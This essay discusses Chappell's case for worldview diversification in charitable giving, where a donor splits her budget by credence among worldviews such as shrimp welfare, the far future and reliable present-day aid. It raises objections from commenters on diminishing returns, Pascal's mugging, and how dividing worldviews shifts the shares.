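Chappell defends worldview diversification in his 2026 essay on the train to crazy town. He thinks moral reasoning can go wrong in two opposite ways. The easy dupe accepts any argument she can't refute, so anyone cleverer can talk her into anything. Even philosophers often can't find the flaw in a plausible argument. The dogmatist dismisses every strange conclusion, as people dismissed the case against slavery when common sense accepted it. Chappell thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our generation were the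 first without such blind spots.

His solution is to imagine delegating decisions to several agents, each acting for one worldview and controlling a share of the budget. One agent might look after shrimp, another the distant future, and a third the most reliable ways of helping people today. Each share grows or shrinks with the worldview's credibility. The dupe then loses only a small share of the budget to a mistake, and the dogmatist can't cut a credible worldview's share to nothing.

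Chappell grants that maximizing might be right for an ideal reasoner. But he doesn't trust people to do it well, partly because their calculations can easily leave out how quickly a cause runs out of good uses for money.

Chappell also uses this argument against people who ignore unusual causes, such as shrimp or the distant future. If a cause might matter enormously, he says, a person needs to be extremely confident that it doesn't before she can justify giving it nothing. He therefore thinks that ignoring these causes requires an eccentric philosophy, though the people who ignore them often assume that funding them does. In 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that animals either don't matter morally or matter so much that they outweigh everything else, and that he preferred to stop following the argument to protect his sanity. Diversification would let him accept that animals might matter enormously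 and give them a share of his effort, but not all of it.

This approach is harder to apply to the button, because it can't be partly pressed. Chappell therefore distinguishes two kinds of speculative reasoning. He welcomes speculation, such as the idea that shrimp may suffer, that widens our options and protects us against more kinds of moral disaster. He thinks we should discuss but not act on speculation that narrows our options or exposes us to new dangers. His examples include double-or-nothing gambles with the world, putting people into machines that give them pleasant illusions, and stealing or killing for a good cause. For stealing and killing, he adds the common-sense test for exceptions.

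This distinction gives the right answer about the button, but some proposals fall on both sides of it. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might protect people from extreme warming, but it might also disrupt the rains that millions of farmers depend on. To know whether the idea reduces our exposure to disaster, we would have to estimate both risks with the kind of calculation Chappell wants us to distrust.

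He has a similar difficulty with Pascal's mugging. He says that a made-up number isn't enough to give a worldview a share of the budget, and that we have to judge without a formula whether a claim is credible. If we mistakenly include a worldview, we lose only its small share. This works if mistakes are rare, but a donor who gave 1 per cent to each of 60 worthless causes would waste most of her money.

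### Diminishing returns and how to divide worldviews

One commenter on the essay pointed out that people who maximize expected choiceworthiness will diversify anyway if they have enough money, because the best opportunities in each area run out. Another replied that hardly any donors in the movement give enough for this to matter. The first then asked why grantmakers support so many projects, even within a single area. The second answered that what grantmakers do doesn't show what they ought to do, and that diversification is good but needs a justification other than diminishing returns.

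Even diminishing returns would not justify Chappell's shares. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a cause adds the same amount of good. A donor who wants to do the most good should then divide her money in proportion to the expected stakes. In the earlier example these are 50 and 9.5, so future generations would get 84 per cent of her budget rather than 5 per cent.

The first commenter also thought donors should spend more on reducing their uncertainty, for instance by funding research on which animals can suffer. This fits either method, since a donor who learned that shrimp feel nothing could move the money meant for shrimp elsewhere.

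A reader who liked the idea asked how many of these imaginary agents one person could manage, given how many causes there are. Chappell suggested adding one only where there is a conflict of principle between different kinds of values. His own three categories are reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and long shots with a large possible effect. He would separate human from animal suffering only if he thought they were deeply different.

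If each worldview's share strictly follows our credence in it, splitting a worldview makes no difference, because its parts' shares add up to the original. But few people have exact credences in moral theories, so someone with Chappell's three categories may simply give a third of her money to each. If she then separates animal from human suffering and gives a quarter to each of the four categories, the share that goes to reducing suffering rises from a third to a half, although she has learned nothing new.

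A donor who sets shares by credence alone also ignores what the money could achieve. Suppose she has a credence of 1 per cent in a view on which spending 2 per cent of her budget would prevent a catastrophe and spending any less would achieve nothing. She would give 1 per cent to the view, and that money would be wasted. Chappell considers letting the stakes influence the shares, but he doesn't see how to do this without bringing back swamping, and he accepts that some arbitrariness is a real drawback of his approach.

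He also makes a potentially very large exception. He cares most about how society as a whole divides its resources, so someone who thinks that shrimp get far too little may do best to give everything she has to helping them. The commenter who raised diminishing returns suggested that this might also apply to large funders, since even a foundation that directs more than $1 billion a year controls only about 0.001 per cent of the world's annual output. If so, hardly any donor has to diversify, and one who puts all her money into a single strange cause can say that she is offsetting how everyone else spends theirs.
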